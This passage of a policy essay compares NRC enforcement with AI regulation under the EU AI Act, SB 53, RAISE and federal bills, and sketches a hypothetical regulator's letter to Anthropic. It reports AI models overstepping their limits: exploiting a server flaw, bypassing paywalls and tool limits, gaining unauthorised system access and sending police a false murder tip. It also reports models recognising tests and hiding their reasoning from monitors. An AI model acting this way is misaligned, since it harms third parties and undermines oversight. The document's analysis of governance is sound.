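If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The developer may have to provide access to the model and its source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

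Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its obligations, or reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply with one.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. The result is much like a confirmatory order, in that the company ends the dispute and the regulator gets promises it can enforce. The European version is narrower because it covers only measures against systemic risk, while a confirmatory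 order can deal with almost any safety problem.

These binding commitments probably come from EU competition law, not nuclear regulation. Article 9 of the EU's 2003 competition regulation uses very similar wording to let the Commission make a company's commitments binding, and that regulation expressly allows a fine for breaking them. The AI Act's list of grounds for a fine includes failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, but does not mention binding commitments separately. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission must show some other breach before imposing a fine, although a court might well reject that argument.

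Fines under Article 101 of the EU AI Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The NRC's daily maximum of $372,240 does not rise with the licensee's size. The European Commission can also fine a developer for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information or for refusing access to a model. When setting a fine, it must take into account any commitments the developer has made.

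These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028, Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The amending law did not delay the powers over general-purpose models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their additional duties. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients, mostly companies not already in informal contact with the office. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a request, but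 says it is in close contact with both.

In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its AI agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. A spokesman then said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported in late November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. All known uses of the new powers so far involve gathering information, so the binding commitments remain untested.

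*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act expressly directs authorities to respond to a serious incident involving a high-risk AI system, but lets the European Commission decide whether to act after one involving a systemic-risk model. The model's developer must propose corrective measures when it reports the incident, as an NRC licensee sometimes does before the NRC issues a confirmatory action letter.

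Staffing may limit how often the Commission can use its powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism within Europe over the pace and resources of enforcement. If the AI Office deals with the largest developers mainly through informal contact, outsiders will find it hard to learn what those companies have promised.

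### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mainly on transparency. Large frontier AI developers must publish a safety framework, explain significant changes to it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general enforces these duties in court, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The law gives no official the power to order a developer to stop training a model or to withdraw one.

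SB 53 does give legal force to a developer's own promises. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to follow its published framework, which makes the framework more binding than a confirmatory action letter. But the developer writes the framework itself and can revise it as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it. The NRC, by contrast, sends a letter only once it is satisfied with the actions the licensee has agreed to take.

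Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. As agreed at signing, it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and does not empower the state to order a developer to stop.

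The two states therefore have something like the NRC's fines without its licences or orders. The maximum fine for a single violation is higher than the NRC's, but it is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. If such a company decides that paying the fine is cheaper than complying, the state has no licence to revoke.

### Federal bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closer to a nuclear-style regime. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went to the Senate commerce committee. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they took part. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

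The federal government does not need a dedicated AI regulator to restrict a model. KIberblick cites the US blocks on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as an example of how quickly a model can become unavailable in Europe.

Two recent Supreme Court decisions, described in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), would also affect any new agency modelled on the NRC. In June 2026, the court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. In an earlier decision, *Jarkesy*, it barred an agency from deciding a civil penalty case for securities fraud in-house. Whether that ruling applies to other kinds of cases is debatable, but a federal AI regulator might have to go to court to collect a disputed fine, as California's attorney general already does.

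## Where the nuclear comparison fits AI and where it fails

No AI regulator has sent a developer anything like a confirmatory action letter, but one could be drafted for a real event. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, voluntarily stopped a risky activity and named a condition for resuming it. The NRC would write a letter in a similar situation.

### The October 2026 incidents

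According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude models took four kinds of unintended action. They exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal.

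The sensitive form collected tips for the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not barred it from filling in forms. On July 18 the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented sighting of someone "matching the description". The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

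Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, the tests it runs on its own models. Access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

### A letter to Anthropic

Suppose a US AI regulator had the NRC's powers and agreed on terms with Anthropic by telephone on October 13. The letter outlined here is hypothetical, and its dates and numbers are illustrative.

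The regulator would first explain that it was concerned because Claude models had acted on other people's websites in ways Anthropic did not intend, and because the company took more than two months to notice one case. It would then name the people who reached the agreement and list what Anthropic had promised.

| Commitment | Date | Proof of completion |
|---|---|---|
| Keep live internet access off for all internal evaluations | From October 9 until the regulator agrees to lift the suspension | Network records open to inspection |
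| Search past records for similar actions and notify everyone affected | November 13 | A list of the records searched, and an outside reviewer's second search of a sample |
| Extend real-time monitoring to forms, paywalls and other access limits | December 1 | Results of a test by an outside body |
| Report any new incident | Within three days of discovery | A written report to the regulator |

The third commitment would build on an automatic monitor that Anthropic already has, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The monitor looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But Haiku 4.5 was meant to have internet access when it wrote to the police, so a monitor built to detect escapes might well have missed the tip.

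Anthropic's condition for lifting the suspension leaves open what counts as reliable and who decides, but the letter could specify both. For example, it could require the monitor to stop all 300 forbidden actions that an outside tester stages on copies of real websites. A monitor that misses 1% of such actions would pass only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A pass would therefore be good evidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of forbidden actions, but only if the staged actions resemble the real ones. The regulator would review the results and lift the suspension in writing.

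A regulator would probably ask for more than Anthropic volunteered. The suspension covers evaluations, but the company's report also deals with how its staff rely on Claude for ordinary work.

The letter would mainly add a second party, the regulator. Anthropic can end its own suspension whenever it likes, and in February 2026 it dropped its earlier unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a Center for AI Safety statement held that decision against it that November. A letter modelled on the NRC's would not make the suspension legally binding, but Anthropic would have to tell the regulator before changing the terms, and the regulator could respond with an order.

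The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has followed much of the process of a confirmatory action letter without a regulator. After AI agents in one of its tests acted against real people, it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and committed to tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had made these changes by October 1 and could resume most of the work. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the effort, but AISI itself announced that it had done enough. An organisation can evidently set good conditions for itself, but it is harder for outsiders to trust its own decision that it has met them.

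Whether a letter would be the right tool for Anthropic is debatable. Incidents with minimal impact might not have met the NRC's 2024 test for a letter, though they would fit the looser 2026 definition better. The NRC also tells its staff to use an order if a company might not keep its word, and a sceptic could cite the February decision as grounds for one. However, changing a company policy is different from breaking an agreement with a regulator, and Anthropic disclosed the October cases itself. A letter seems reasonable for a suspension of a few weeks, with a confirmatory order if the suspension had to last much longer.

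### Leverage

The NRC can back its letters with the threat of an order suspending a licence, but US law does not require AI developers to have one. The White House framework for advanced models, which was due to be completed in August 2026, was made voluntary by a June executive order, according to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. At a White House meeting in September, technology leaders including Anthropic's chief executive signed an agreement to police themselves, which President Trump called "morally binding", ABC News reported. Britain offers no more leverage for now. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that the institute wants to contribute to technical standards and is not seeking to mandate requirements.

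The US government can get a model withdrawn even without a licensing law. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* links to a report that Anthropic disabled a new model after a White House security directive. But a developer cannot infer from one directive what would happen if it refused a much smaller request, such as keeping its tests offline. NRC licensees can at least read a published policy on when the agency issues orders.

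A licence could also give a regulator a threat too drastic to be credible. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and shutting one down would disrupt many customers, so the company might reasonably doubt that the regulator would do it. The nuclear regulator addresses this problem by suspending only the dangerous activity. At the Westinghouse fuel plant, for example, the commitments concerned restarting some of the uranium processing. An AI regulator could similarly suspend internet-connected tests without restricting the company's products.

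### Fines and lost income

The NRC's fines would be far too small to matter to a frontier developer. Fortune, citing a securities filing, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. The NRC's maximum fine of $372,240 per violation per day is about 0.2% of that, or roughly three minutes of revenue. California's maximum of $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum is 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days of revenue, which would be significant for a company of any size.

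A reactor owner stands to lose more money from a shutdown than from a fine. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) puts the output of a large conventional reactor at up to one gigawatt, or 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a shutdown costs the owner $960,000 a day in lost sales, about two and a half times the NRC's maximum daily fine. The owner saves little by not running the reactor, because fuel is a small part of a nuclear plant's costs. At that rate, a two-year shutdown like the one at Davis-Besse would cost about $700 million, compared with the record fine of $5.45 million in that case.

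How much a comparable shutdown would cost an AI developer depends on what the regulator stops. Taking all of Anthropic's models off the market would cost it up to $185 million a day in revenue, a figure that would rise as the company grew, without anyone updating a table of fines. Keeping its internal tests offline would cost much less, because the tests bring in no revenue. The company would lose mainly time, although a delayed release can be expensive in a competitive market. Higher stakes also give the company a stronger motive to mislead the regulator, as Davis-Besse showed.

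### What the regulator can see

The NRC stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Its rules have long required plants to report emergencies within an hour and many lesser events within four or eight hours. On September 28, Anthropic discovered the false police tip the model had sent 72 days earlier. The company told the police nine days later, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

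The White House has required AI companies to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). A reporting duty might have shortened the nine days if it covered an incident this minor, but it could not have shortened the 72 days, because the company had not yet noticed the incident.

In an earlier search, in the summer of 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what its models did in tests, and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. The company discovered the gap in August while collecting material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. METR did not find the case, but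 Anthropic might not have found it either without having to prepare for an outside review, which is modest evidence that inspections help even before they begin.

An AI developer can log almost everything a model does, whereas a reactor inspector can check only a sample of the equipment and the work. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as severe. A regulator with access to the same logs could run its own search and check more thoroughly than any resident inspector can. It would still have to trust that the logs were complete, and probably also rely on an AI model to read them.

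The logs may also become less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected. A log would still show that a model submitted a form, but it might not show why. Not knowing why matters more for judging whether the company has fixed the cause of an incident than for proving that the incident happened.

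### Measuring risk

The NRC can rank problems at a reactor partly because engineers can estimate how much each one raises the chance of an accident. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and multiply that frequency by the chance that the safety systems fail. For example, if a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and its backup systems fail one time in 1,000, that sequence leads to an accident about once in 20,000 years. The engineers then add up the results for all the sequences to get the total risk.

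This method took time to become useful. Guerra and Khlaaf trace it to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which estimated the chances of core damage, of a release of radiation from the reactor's containment, and of illness or death among the people exposed. The study relied on uncertain data about equipment and overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing parts. An earthquake can disable the power supply and the backup together, so multiplying their separate failure rates understates the risk. The NRC moved away from the study in 1979 but kept developing the method. Some plants now calculate their risk in real time and use the result to extend certain repair deadlines by up to 30 days. By September 2025 the NRC had approved 65 of 71 applications to do this.

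Nobody can yet do the same for an AI model. A valve works the same way whether or not an inspector is testing it, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Haiku 4.5 had the same problem. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests because the model had shown many clear signs of recognising all three scenarios, according to a passage of its safety documentation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Those tests involved extreme situations such as attempted murder, so better results would probably not have predicted a false police tip. But in this case a developer decided that it could not rely on its own measurement.

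If Claude recognised the hypothetical letter's 300 staged actions as a test, it might behave better than usual or try harder to avoid the monitor. Either way, the 1% figure would no longer describe real use. The tester could reduce the problem by replaying actions from past incidents, since the monitor's response to a recorded action does not depend on whether Claude recognises a test. However, that would show only that the monitor catches known kinds of misbehaviour.

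A regulator could still use the enforcement ladder without a risk estimate. The United States licensed reactors for years before 1975, relying on safety margins, backup systems and a list of accidents that each plant had to withstand. Even now the NRC can assign a severity level without calculating a probability. A regulator could grade the police tip the same way. The tip had no actual consequences, but it could have wasted some police time or brought suspicion on an innocent person. Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic acted wilfully, and the company found the problem itself. If a rule had prohibited the tip, it would probably be a minor or level IV violation. The method works less well for a model that might do something much worse than it has ever done, which is the case AI regulators worry about most.

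### Stopping the activity

A reactor stays where it is, and the NRC can easily tell whether it is producing power. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that someone can copy. If a thief or the developer has put the weights on computers outside the developer's control, an order to the developer will not stop the model from running there.

The four kinds of incident in Anthropic's October report all occurred in evaluations or internal use, so controlling the release of models would not have prevented any of them. AISI warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. A nuclear-style regulator would therefore need authority over what happens inside AI companies, as the NRC has over its licensees.

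While a model stays with its developer, stopping it can be easier than stopping a reactor. A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown and needs cooling for a long time, whereas a developer can end a test or cut its internet connection at once. Anthropic and AISI both stopped whole categories of tests. The data centres that train frontier models are also large and immobile, which is one reason Belfield's proposal relies on controlling chips. A regulator could see whether a data centre was running, but without access to the company's records it would have trouble telling whether the computers were running a forbidden test or serving ordinary customers.

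### Independence and cost

Some critics of the NRC think it is too strict, while others think it is too easily influenced. President Trump took the first view in Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025. He accused the agency of guarding against remote risks without regard for the harm of building too few reactors, and set an 18-month limit for decisions on new ones. He also told the NRC to revise its oversight of existing reactors to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks".

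The NRC's record of meeting deadlines only partly answers the president's criticism. In each fiscal year from 2022 to 2025, the agency completed 99% of its final safety evaluations for operating reactors on schedule, and in 2025 these reviews took an average of 87% of the allotted time. But these figures cover requests from existing plants, while the president's main complaint was about new ones, and a review can take too long even if it meets its deadline.

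Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that the government is eroding the NRC's independence. They say that AI companies want nuclear power for their data centres quickly, and that the government uses a supposed AI arms race to justify closer control of the regulator. They particularly object to reconsidering long-established radiation standards without well-tested replacements. They make a good case that political pressure on the NRC has grown, which is a separate question from whether plants have become less safe.

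Both criticisms can be true, because an agency can take too long to approve a new design and still be too lenient with an existing plant, as the Inspector General thought the NRC had been with Davis-Besse.

For AI, the complaint about slowness applies mainly to licensing. An 18-month review would take longer than most frontier models remain the newest available, but a regulator and a developer could agree on a confirmatory action letter within days. Cost should be a smaller obstacle. The NRC spends roughly $1 billion a year, about as much as Anthropic earns in five or six days, and recovers most of it in fees from the companies it regulates. Some of those fees are hourly charges for reviewing applications. In his order, the president criticises these charges as a reward for slow work. An AI regulator could avoid that incentive by charging developers a flat annual fee.

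An AI regulator's independence would be harder to secure. Guerra and Khlaaf blame the pressure on the NRC partly on companies that an AI regulator would oversee. Since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling, the president could probably also remove the regulator's head. A developer with allies in the White House might then refuse a confirmatory action letter because it expected the president to block the order that should follow.
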